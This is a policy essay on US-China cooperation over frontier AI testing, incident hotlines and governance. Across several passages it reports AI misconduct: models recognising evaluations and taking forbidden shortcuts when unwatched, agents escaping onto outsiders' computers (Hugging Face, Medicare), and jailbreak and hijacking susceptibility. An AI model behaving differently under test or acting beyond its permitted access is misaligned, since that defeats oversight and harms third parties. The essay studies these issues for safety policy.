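| July 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | Overall ability like that of an American model from six months earlier; refused none of ten tasks in building software attacks |
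| July 2026, with UK AISI | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Reached step 17 of 32 on average in the simulated network, against 28.5 for the best American models |

Some results in the series were more favorable to Chinese developers. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent, whereas in 2025 DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than American models to follow an attacker's instructions. GLM-5.2 also answered fewer sensitive biological questions than other Chinese models, though still many more than American ones.

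Shanghai AI Lab and CAISI tested the same model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, within a few months of each other. Shanghai AI Lab placed it below the yellow line for cyberattacks, while CAISI reported how easily jailbreaks and hijacking could misdirect it. These results are compatible because the Chinese test measured the model's capabilities and the American tests measured its susceptibility to manipulation. But a reader who wanted to know how dangerous R1-0528 was would have found the first result reassuring and the second alarming.

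CAISI's results can vary slightly even on the same test. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24 percent in the assessment with UK AISI two weeks later. The difference is larger than the first report's margin of error, so something in the set-up may have changed.

### Who can test whose models

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers, so Zhipu did not have to agree and could not see the questions. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat the test, and the downloaded copy will not change between runs.

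Kimi K3 was harder to test because UK AISI and CAISI examined it before Moonshot had released the weights. The way it was hosted limited them to a small set of cyber tests. UK AISI planned to test it on the same basis as other open-weight models once the weights were public.

Outsiders can send questions to a closed model if its owner sells to them, and Shanghai AI Lab presumably did something like this with the five closed models in its 2025 evaluation. But the owner sees the questions, can change the model between tests, and controls the safeguards. CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. A Chinese team with an ordinary account would be testing the model and its safeguards together, so a low score could come from either.

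American testers can therefore learn much more about most Chinese models than Chinese testers can learn about the best American ones. Chinese engineers might reasonably find an exchange of results unfair, even if both sides handed over equally long reports. The imbalance is only partial, since ByteDance and Alibaba keep some of their best models closed. Tests of a downloaded model can also miss some risks. CAISI left GLM-5.2's safety training in place, although a determined attacker could remove it, and says its results on safeguards show only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts.

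OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that rivals can agree to test each other's closed models. In the summer of 2025, each ran its own tests on the other's publicly released models, and they published their findings at the same time. The tests put the models in simulated situations to see whether they would help with abuse, flatter users, sabotage work or try to preserve themselves. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while its GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with abuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

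An American and a Chinese developer could copy most of this arrangement. Each would keep its questions private until the test, and publishing results at the same time would make it awkward for either to boast about the other's failures. The exercise was easier for OpenAI and Anthropic because they work under the same government. They also tested models already on sale, so neither had to show the other anything unreleased.

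### Joint tests without the two main countries

Governments have also run joint tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links several countries' AI safety institutes. China is not a member. The United States helped found the network but is not among the participants named for two of its main exercises, so American and Chinese testers have not met there.

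The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes an exercise that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, with help from Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Australia. American and Chinese engineers would need a similar exercise, because a model may refuse a request in English and answer it in Chinese. If the translation makes the request vaguer, testers may wrongly conclude that the model is safer.

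The network's third exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The testers noticed that agents could mishandle private data even when nobody was attacking them, for example because they did not correctly identify who was allowed to see it. Human and automated graders sometimes disagreed about whether an agent had done something wrong.

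The Singaporean and South Korean institutes followed this up with a joint test of one narrow problem that a larger group had come across (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026). The United States and China could try the same format, and leaks of customers' data would be a less sensitive first subject than hacking. Their engineers would probably also disagree about what counts as a leak, since privacy customs differ. It would help if people from both countries graded the same answers before trusting an automated grader with the rest.

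### A nuclear classifier

A partnership within the United States shows how two organizations can build a safety tool when one has secret information and the other has the AI model. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, on a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It should let through a student's question about how reactors work but stop someone trying to build a bomb.

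The agency supplied a list of signs that a conversation might be dangerous. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the partners then tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts, and the agency checked whether it had classified them correctly. Because the prompts were invented, Anthropic did not have to give the government its customers' conversations.

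Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96 percent accurate in preliminary testing and has deployed it on real conversations with Claude. It also planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

Accuracy on a test set does not show how often an alarm will be right in practice. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would flag almost 10,000 harmless ones along with the ten dangerous ones. Engineers from two countries who compared such classifiers would need to exchange the rates of both false alarms and missed dangers, since a single percentage can hide either.

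China has its own nuclear experts and AI companies, so it could build a classifier without seeing the NNSA's list of warning signs. The two sides could then compare how they wrote the prompts, how often their classifiers failed and how they handled false alarms. They should keep their lists of warning signs to themselves, because a bomb-maker could use them to avoid detection.

### Two teams and one model

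Suppose an American team and a Chinese team each give the same open-weight model 200 hacking tasks. The American team records 48 successes (24 percent) and the Chinese team records 76 (38 percent). Before either team questions the other's work, they should check whether chance could explain the gap of 14 percentage points.

Together the teams recorded 124 successes in 400 attempts, or 31 percent. If that were the model's real success rate for both teams, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance, would be

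√(0.31 × 0.69 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points. The actual gap is about three times as large. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this big, in one direction or the other, only about once in 400 comparisons, so it is a poor explanation.

This calculation treats each task as a separate piece of evidence. If the 200 tasks were really 20 problems in ten versions each, and the model always solved all ten versions or none, each team would have only 20 separate results. The gap would then be about one standard error, and luck would be a perfectly good explanation. But if the tasks really are separate, the teams have to look for a cause. They should compare:

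1. **The model.** They may have downloaded different versions, or one team may have compressed the model to save memory.
2. **The tasks.** One set may be easier, or translation may have changed it. If the questions were online before the developer trained the model, it may have learned the answers.
3. **Refusals.** Suppose the model refused 50 of the American team's tasks and the team counted them as failures. It solved 48 of the other 150, or 32 percent. If the refused tasks were of average difficulty, the remaining gap with the Chinese team is small enough for chance to explain.
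4. **Attempts.** A model with a 24 percent chance on each task has a 42 percent chance of succeeding at least once in two independent tries. If the Chinese team allowed a second try, that could account for the whole gap.
5. **Help.** A better prompt, more tools or a larger budget can all raise the score.
6. **Grading.** One team may have given credit for a partial attack while the other wanted a complete one. Each team can grade some of the other's records to find out.
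7. **Signs of a test.** One team's tasks may have looked more artificial, and the model may have behaved differently as a result.

If the two teams used the same tasks, they can examine each task that only one team's model solved. The engineers should then repeat the test, changing one setting at a time. Rerunning 20 tasks would not be enough to measure a 14-point gap, but anyone comparing the two sets of records would soon notice 50 refusals.

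### Where comparisons go wrong

Unlike the invented teams, real teams often can't look at each other's tasks, because testers keep good questions secret. Once a question is public, developers may train on it, sometimes by accident, and a high score is then weak evidence about the model.

DeepSeek V4's measured lag behind American models depends greatly on the choice of test questions. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 was about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI estimated the lag at eight months. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On PortBench, a secret CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 percent. CAISI attributes the difference between the two estimates to DeepSeek reporting the tests on which its model did well.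 CAISI may be right, and some of the gap also appears on a public hacking test, but DeepSeek's engineers cannot inspect PortBench for mistakes or for tasks that happen to suit American models.

National loyalty can also affect which results people emphasise. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". One of the tests counted how often models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. The result may interest American buyers, but no Chinese institute could sign a joint report that included it. CAISI's later reports are drier and include results that favour the Chinese models, such as the finding that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

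The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a November report that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The concern is reasonable, since a developer could train a model to misbehave only when it sees a particular phrase. But anyone who takes this view of all Chinese models will not be reassured by a good test result, however carefully the two sides produced it. Beijing could suspect American models for the same reason.

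The newest problem is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. If a model behaves well only during tests, its scores overstate its safety. In 96 percent of runs in a UK AISI test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI learns mental arithmetic and can dodge monitoring?"), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

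*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes tests by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Neo Research found that within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.2 recognised tests but gave little idea of how much this changed its behaviour. A fairly simple way to start measuring the effect is to tell the model it is being tested, as peralice (2026) did in a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. With one added sentence saying that the model was in a benchmark of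 agents' behaviour, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34 to 7 percent, compared with a fall from 57 to only 53 percent for the older Fable 5.1.

The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial situation, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The method would still suit an exchange between countries, because each team could run its own tasks with and without such a sentence and report the difference without revealing the questions. A large difference would be a clear reason not to trust the scores. A small one would not prove that the model behaves the same outside tests, because it may have recognised the test without being told.

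### Testing in parallel, through a third party or by a common method

Engineers can deal with secrecy and national bias in several ways. Some of these make it easier to notice when a model suspects it is being tested, though none makes such a model behave naturally.

| Approach | What the two sides share | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test in parallel | The name of the model and the final scores | Can start at once, with no access to the other side's work | Nobody can explain a disagreement |
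| Neutral third party | Questions, and perhaps model access, with the third party only | The same people run both sides' tests in the same way | Both sides must trust it to keep secrets and contain the models |
| Common method, separate questions | Instructions for writing, running and grading the test | Each side can check the other's procedure without seeing its questions | The two sets of questions may not be equally hard |

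Shanghai AI Lab and CAISI already do roughly parallel testing, though they do not coordinate. Agreeing to test the same version of the same model in the same month would be an improvement. But as the 48 and 76 successes show, people can disagree over two final scores without having the information they need to resolve the disagreement.

A third party could run both countries' secret test questions under the same conditions. Singapore is an obvious candidate, since its institute has run joint tests and the country has independent testers such as Neo Research. The third party would still need the owners' consent to test closed models. It would also hold both countries' most dangerous questions, which would make it a very attractive target for spies.

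Running the tests also carries risks. In August, UK AISI reported that its agents had used their internet access to act against real people during a cyber test. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests. If a similar accident in a shared test hit a Chinese or American company, officials might not believe it was an accident.

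For dangerous subjects, the best arrangement seems to be sharing test methods but not the questions. Software is less of an obstacle than it might seem, since both sides know Inspect, and UK AISI publicly released more of its testing tools in June. To stop anyone from replacing questions after seeing the results, each team could publish a digital fingerprint of its questions beforehand. The fingerprint would not reveal the questions, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them.

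The teams can also correct for one set of questions being harder. Each team would run the same few open-weight models on its own questions. If these models average 20 percent on the American questions and 35 percent on the Chinese ones, the odds of success are about 2.2 times as high on the Chinese set. If an American developer then reports that its closed model scored 50 percent on the American set, the Chinese team can expect it to score about 68 percent on the Chinese set. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the Chinese questions are easier for all models to the same degree, and it would be invalid if a model had already seen one of the sets. The Chinese team could still compare the estimate with its own test results without seeing the American questions.

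A first exercise could avoid the problem of access by using only open-weight models. Each team would run one American and one Chinese model on the same 200 harmless programming-security tasks, save the complete records, and exchange them before either side publicized the results.

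## Warning the other side about a serious AI incident

A government that has to warn another about a runaway AI system may have only hours to do it, and it will know much less than engineers who can spend weeks explaining a gap between two test scores. The two governments announced an incident channel for such warnings in September, but each government's text has only one sentence about it.

### What Washington and Beijing have settled

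Bessent has described the channel's scope in two ways. On 20 September he proposed notifications of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how they would work, as Lim and Kok reported. In November he spoke of each government quickly notifying the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes.

These versions cover different events. If a criminal in a third country downloaded a Chinese model and used it to shut down an American hospital, the September version would probably apply, because the attack could threaten national security. Under the November version, someone would have to decide whether a downloaded copy is still China's model. Under either version, the developer could not report the attack, because the model would be running on the criminal's computer. The channel therefore suits closed models and models still in development,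 because their developers can see what the models do.

The governments have still not said which events call for a warning or who will staff the channel, and neither has publicly accepted a duty to answer. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's CNBC interview after the Shenzhen summit does not mention the channel.

Washington may resist a firm duty to answer. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). But both the United States and China have already accepted such a duty for nuclear accidents. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about Chernobyl for two days, until staff at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. A convention written that year, which both countries have joined,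 obliges governments to report nuclear accidents that may affect other countries and to respond promptly, as far as they reasonably can, when an affected country asks for more information.

Who would staff the line is equally undecided. In the 2024 talks, China's internet regulator and industry ministry had only supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs, though they know the AI companies far better than the diplomats who led the talks do. On the American side, Bessent's Treasury has done most of the negotiating, but the government's model testers work at the Commerce Department and its civilian cyber-defence staff work at Homeland Security. Whoever answers the line will need to be able to reach these people at any hour.

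There may also be a second line for military crises. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the governments agreed at the same summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. A warning about a drone that fires by mistake belongs on the military line, and one about a runaway software agent belongs on the civilian line. But in the first hour of a cyber incident, nobody may know whether it is military or civilian.

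### A standing dialogue around the hotline

The fullest design comes from Godek and Elmgren at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They propose a standing US-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, or AIRID, with four functions:

1. Agree on definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents.
2. Regularly share information on risks, incidents and each country's rules.
3. Set procedures for notifying the other side of an incident.
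4. Consult after an incident and review what happened.

The governments have announced only the third of these functions, and it depends on the others. The first function is needed so that an official who receives a message about a "loss of control" knows what the sender means by it. Routine sharing gives the two teams a reason to talk between incidents, so that they recognise each other's names when one happens. A review afterwards lets each side check whether the original warning was accurate, and accurate warnings make a government easier to believe the next time.

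A coordinating group led by representatives appointed by each government would run the dialogue, much as in the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the annual cabinet-level talks of the Obama years. Below it, subgroups would bring in technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, in both military and civilian fields. Godek and Elmgren would leave physical military AI, such as drones, to existing defence channels, which officials would first adapt.

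The seats for industry are the biggest difference from Bessent's proposal, which had no role for companies. They raise a problem, because an OpenAI employee cannot describe an accident at Anthropic or promise that Google will act on a warning. An industry association could fill the seats, but the Frontier Model Forum has been helping its members catch Chinese firms copying their models, so Chinese delegates might not welcome it.

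Godek and Elmgren would introduce the dialogue in phases. It would make sense to begin with definitions and a list of contacts, then practise with an invented incident, then send real warnings. Joint reviews should probably come last, because a company would have to explain its failure to people who work with its competitors.

### How the maritime agreement has worked

Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two countries' defence ministers signed in January 1998. It set up regular meetings for officers to discuss safety at sea and in the air. It did not create a hotline, and at first it had no detailed rules for encounters.

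Its first big test came in April 2001, when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for eleven days while diplomats negotiated their release. Officers did not meet under the agreement until September, when they discussed in Guam how to avoid another collision. The agreement was useful for reviewing the collision but did little during the crisis. In 2014 and 2015 the two militaries wrote rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air, and the agreement's meetings gave officers a regular place to review how well both sides had followed them.

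China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. China blamed American surveillance flights near its coast. More meetings might not have helped much, because Chinese pilots were probably flying close on purpose, to discourage the Americans from coming.

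The United States and the Soviet Union did better with a similar 1972 agreement. Their naval officers met nearly every year, even when relations were bad, and dangerous encounters fell sharply. Both navies sailed all over the world and wanted to do so without collisions. China would rather American ships stay away, so its officers have less reason to make encounters comfortable.

An AI channel could work for some events and not for others. No company wants its agents to escape, and a warning about an escape serves both countries, much as the 1972 agreement did. Cyber-espionage is deliberate, and officials who raised it over the channel would probably get the sort of answers that American officers got about intercepts. Godek and Elmgren are right that such a dialogue can last if it stays narrow. The maritime dialogue has lasted 28 years, with a gap of more than two years when relations were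 at their worst.

### The route of a warning

Suppose an American developer finds its AI agents operating on someone else's computers. The engineers on duty can stop the agents, but they usually cannot decide to tell the government. Senior managers and lawyers make that decision, and they will first want to know whether a fault or a hacker caused the incident and whether the victim will sue. They may easily take two days to decide.

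State laws generally give developers days to report a serious incident. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A New York law due to take effect in January 2027 sets a limit of 72 hours. Under California's act, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurts nobody might therefore not qualify. The reports go to California's emergency services office, which may pass them to the federal government but has no channel for contacting Beijing.

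Chinese companies have less time to report. Under rules from the Cyberspace Administration that took effect in November 2025, most network operators must report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must do so within one. The rules concern harm to networks and data, so they would cover a break-in by AI agents but not a dangerous ability that engineers find during a test. The first report usually goes to a provincial office, where officials might hesitate to send Beijing bad news about a leading local company.

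American and Chinese companies may also have to report serious incidents to the European Union, whose AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models on its market to notify the EU's AI Office. European officials could therefore hear about an American accident before Chinese officials do.

The next decision is whether to tell the other government. In Washington, the White House would probably want to approve the first few warnings itself, and in Beijing, anything sensitive would go to senior Party officials. Each agency they consult adds hours. Intelligence officers will ask what the message reveals, and trade officials will ask how it affects the next round of tariff talks. The September texts set no deadline. The time difference makes a quick warning harder, since three o'clock on a Friday afternoon in Washington is already Saturday morning in Beijing.

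The receiving government then has to pass the warning to its companies, and it may have reasons not to. Officials may suspect a trick to make their developers switch off a product, or they may want to keep the information for themselves. Since 2021 China has required companies to tell the industry ministry about newly found flaws in their products within 48 hours, and Western researchers have found that China's security services can see such reports. The United States has a formal process for deciding when its agencies may keep a software flaw secret and use it for spying. Engineers on either side could reasonably assume that the other government's hackers would read a detailed warning.

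The first message should be short. It could give the time the event began, the kinds of systems it affected, whether it is still going on, whether the sender thinks a person directed it, and whom to call. It should describe the consequences but not how the AI agents got in. The technical details can follow once the people responsible for the affected software have repaired it.

Even so, the route through both governments is slow. If the American company takes two days, its government one day, and the Chinese government half a day to answer and another day to reach its companies, the warning takes four and a half days. If the company uses its full 15 days, the warning takes more than two weeks. AI agents can do their damage in an afternoon, so the developer should warn the victim directly and at once, wherever the victim is. The government channel is better suited to the slower jobs of preventing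 mistaken retaliation and getting lessons to developers who may have the same fault.

### A draft threshold

A first draft could distinguish three kinds of message, with deadlines that the two governments would have to negotiate:

| Message | When a government sends it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A company has lost control of an AI system that is acting on outsiders' computers, and the effects may reach the other country or look like an attack | Six hours after the government finds out |
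| Notice | The company has regained control, but the system reached outsiders' computers or other developers' models may have the same fault | Seven days |
| Clarification | A serious disruption has no known cause, and one government might blame the other | First answer within twelve hours of a question |

Three events from 2026 show how this might work.

In July, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Lim and Kok. Hugging Face is an American company, but Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish their models there, so the incident concerned China from the start. The draft would call for an alert while the agents were loose and a notice afterwards. Tsinghua CISS, where Xiao Qian works, cites the incident as a reason steady communication between the two countries has become more important.

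Before anyone traced the agents to OpenAI, the intrusion could have looked deliberate to both governments. Chinese officials might have suspected American sabotage of Chinese models, and American officials might have suspected Chinese theft. An alert could have made clear that an American company's agents were responsible and that no government had sent them. Chinese developers could then have checked the files on the site against their own copies for alterations. But OpenAI first had to recognise the agents as its own. A report from the victim would have started the process sooner, so the channel should also accept victims' reports.

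**OpenAI's pause, September.** OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access. The pause began on the day Bessent proposed the alert system in Manhattan, and Trump and Xi met during it.

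If OpenAI had the model under control again within hours, the draft would call for a notice rather than an alert. Chinese developers could have used the notice to check whether their own training systems had a similar gap. But it would also have hurt OpenAI by telling its competitors that the company had stopped work for eleven days. The government could reduce that harm by describing the fault and leaving out the pause, though a developer would still worry that its rivals could guess there had been one. Companies have the most reason to keep quiet about events like this, even though other engineers would probably learn the most from them.

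Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, according to *Tech outages are piling up* (Associated Press, 2026). The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found. Trump was due to meet Xi two days after the last outage, and *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) listed the outages among the troubles Trump faced going into the summit.

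No alert or notice would have been due, because no company had lost control of an AI system. A clarification could still have helped. American officials could have asked on the first day whether China knew of anything that might explain the failures, and China could have denied any part in them.

A bare denial is weak evidence of innocence, since a guilty government would deny responsibility too. Suppose American analysts put the chance that China was responsible at 10 percent. If a guilty government would deny an attack 95 percent of the time and an innocent one always would, the denial lowers their estimate only to about 9.5 percent. Suppose China also offers to trace suspicious traffic that passed through Chinese networks and share the records. If an innocent government would do that 60 percent of the time and a guilty one 10 percent, the estimate falls to about 2 percent. The numbers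 are invented, but the example illustrates why engineers should help write the answer.

The most important message in November might have been one from Washington to Beijing. Once American investigators had ruled out an attack, Washington could have told Beijing so, and Chinese officials would not have had to wonder whether the United States was preparing to retaliate. President Lyndon Johnson sent a similar message in June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* in the eastern Mediterranean. He used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to help the ship.

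The draft leaves at least one gap. EconoTimes reports that in June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, though OpenAI found no sign that it had reached individual patients' records. Australia needed to know, and perhaps China did too, if its developers train models in the same way. But the draft would leave an American official to decide whether to tell China, based on whether the official thinks Chinese models might have the same fault.

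All of these events happened to American companies or institutions. Chinese developers may have had similar accidents and not disclosed them, or may run fewer agents at that scale. If only the American side reported incidents through the channel for a year, Washington would probably conclude that Beijing was hiding something, and might stop sending its own reports.

### Calls that nobody answered

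Critics of hotlines have good evidence. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The two presidents had been connected by a direct line for about a year, but when Bill Clinton tried to reach Jiang Zemin to apologise, Jiang did not take his call for a week. The Americans explained that their planners had used outdated maps, but many Chinese did not believe them, and some still don't.

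The second case is from February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon. Kimmel recounts that Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries had set up for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry later said that the Americans had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. Kimmel fears that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way when an incident is politically sensitive.

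The equipment worked in both cases. Jiang was dealing with furious crowds outside the American embassy, and a friendly call could have made him look weak. Chinese officials also rarely speak to foreigners in a crisis before the leadership has decided what to say. Some Chinese strategists also object that a good hotline makes the Americans more willing to take risks near China, as a seat belt might make a bad driver go faster. The equivalent fear about AI would be that American companies will be careless with their agents because their government can always apologise.

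Chinese commanders do sometimes answer American calls. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a US attack in the last weeks of Trump's first term. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming, and called again in January. Li took both calls. He had something to gain from listening and, because the calls were secret at the time, nothing to lose at home. The Belgrade embassy bombing and the balloon incident, by contrast, were already public before anyone called.

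### Whether engineers would answer

Supporters of a technologist-led channel respond to this record by arguing that working engineers may answer when commanders will not. An engineer who gets a message about a faulty system can start by checking the logs, without having to defend national honour.

The two countries' national cyber-emergency teams provide a way to test the idea, because their engineers have exchanged such messages for years. China's team is CNCERT, and the American one is now part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Both have belonged to the same international forum of incident-response teams. Most of their work together is routine, such as requests to take down a fake banking website.

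The teams did answer each other when the subject was routine. In June 2013, while the two governments were accusing each other of hacking, CNCERT's director Huang Chengqing told China Daily that his team had received 32 cases from the United States in the first four months of the year and had dealt with most of them promptly, except for a few that lacked enough proof. This is one side's account of a modest achievement, but the work took place during one of the worst periods for cyber relations. China's team has also kept meeting its Japanese and South Korean counterparts under a 2011 agreement, through several bad quarrels between their governments.

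Huang also complained that the Americans had publicised other cases without ever telling his team. These were presumably the accusations of state espionage, which engineers could have done little about. The following May the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and China suspended a government working group on cybersecurity that was less than a year old. A new dialogue on cybercrime in 2015 had its own hotline, but the meetings stopped after 2017.

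The teams have also become less neutral. Since late 2024, CNCERT has published accusations of American cyberattacks on Chinese companies and institutions. Its American counterpart signed the September advisory that accused six Chinese developers of copying American models. An engineer at either agency who got a call about a runaway AI agent would now have to consider that the other side might use the answer in its next advisory.

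In an even more worrying case from 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that a vast number of companies use. He privately told the American foundation that maintains it, as supporters of a technologist-led channel would hope. The foundation's volunteers fixed the flaw, which protected people in both countries. That December, China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

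The reply is about half right. Engineers answer when the matter is technical, nobody has publicly blamed their country, and their superiors have already given them permission. The September pause at OpenAI would have met the first two conditions while it was secret, and the Hugging Face break-in would have met them only until newspapers reported it.

The governments can meet the third condition in advance. They could authorise duty staff on each side to acknowledge any message within an hour in agreed words, such as "We have received this and are checking." This reply admits nothing, so no senior official would have to approve it during a crisis. The line should carry text, which people can translate carefully and show to their superiors. Staff should also use it constantly. Operators on the line between Washington and Moscow have sent test messages every hour for decades, so each side learns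 quickly if the other has stopped answering.

Practice would not prevent a leader in Beijing or Washington from ordering the staff to stay silent. In case that happens, the sender should also give the same text to the other country's embassy. Three days before the balloon came down, a senior Chinese embassy official came when American diplomats called him in to discuss it.

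## Getting technical results adopted by governments and companies

An incident line needs two governments willing to staff it with a few duty officers. A safety test needs more cooperation, because developers have to run it and then delay a product when the result is bad. Suppose American and Chinese engineers agree that a developer should hold back any model that gets all the way through the simulated company network in at least a tenth of its attempts. They could publish that rule, but they could not make OpenAI or Moonshot follow it. The rule could also apply to models that companies have already released, since Kimi K3 got through once in ten attempts and the best American models got further on average.

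### The expertise-authority gap

Like Xiao, Asia Society describes an expertise-authority gap between the people who can test models and those who can bind companies. Governing frontier AI takes five kinds of work: testing models, judging threats to national security, weighing the effects on industry, dealing with other countries, and getting political approval. Neither country has an agency that does all five.

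A new threshold needs approval from several offices, each with its own reasons to object. If five offices each had an 80 percent chance of agreeing, and decided independently, all five would agree only about a third of the time. In practice, offices influence one another and a president can overrule them, but most technical proposals never reach a president.

Asia Society accepts that mistrust between the two countries is fundamental, but it argues that talks can fail even when both leaders want them to succeed, because nobody below them has both the knowledge and the power to carry on the work. The incident channel still has no announced staff, which is consistent with this explanation but also with neither president caring very much.

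### CAISI and its rivals in Washington

CAISI knows more about testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. CAISI could run the engineers' test and, if a model crossed the threshold, tell the company and recommend a delay. It has no licensing power and all its agreements are voluntary, so it could not order the delay.

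CAISI's leadership has also been unstable this year. In April the White House pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's science office, left after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of CAISI's parent institute is now also CAISI's acting director. A Chinese institute seeking its American counterpart would have had to deal with three directors in about four months.

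In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they implemented a new executive order. CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still came out in July, so the pause was not complete at first. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the centre was still not publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). While that research is unpublished, engineers in the two countries cannot use it to compare results.

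The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House will alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others think working closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention, which could happen even if the critics are right.

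Several stronger agencies want a say. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, played a large part in drafting the June order, but his office mostly coordinates network defence. The NSA has more technical skill and far more influence, but it breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so Asia Society doubts it belongs in the early talks with China. The Energy Department and its nuclear security agency have evaluated Anthropic's models for nuclear risks under Top Secret conditions since April 2024. They would be useful if the talks turned to weapons, but they have no power over model releases either.

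### The June 2026 executive order

In May, Trump called off a ceremony to sign an order on frontier models because he disliked the text. He told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Fortune (2026). He signed a version on 2 June without a ceremony.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for early government access. A model above a set threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model", a decision the NSA's director makes after consulting other officials. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together.

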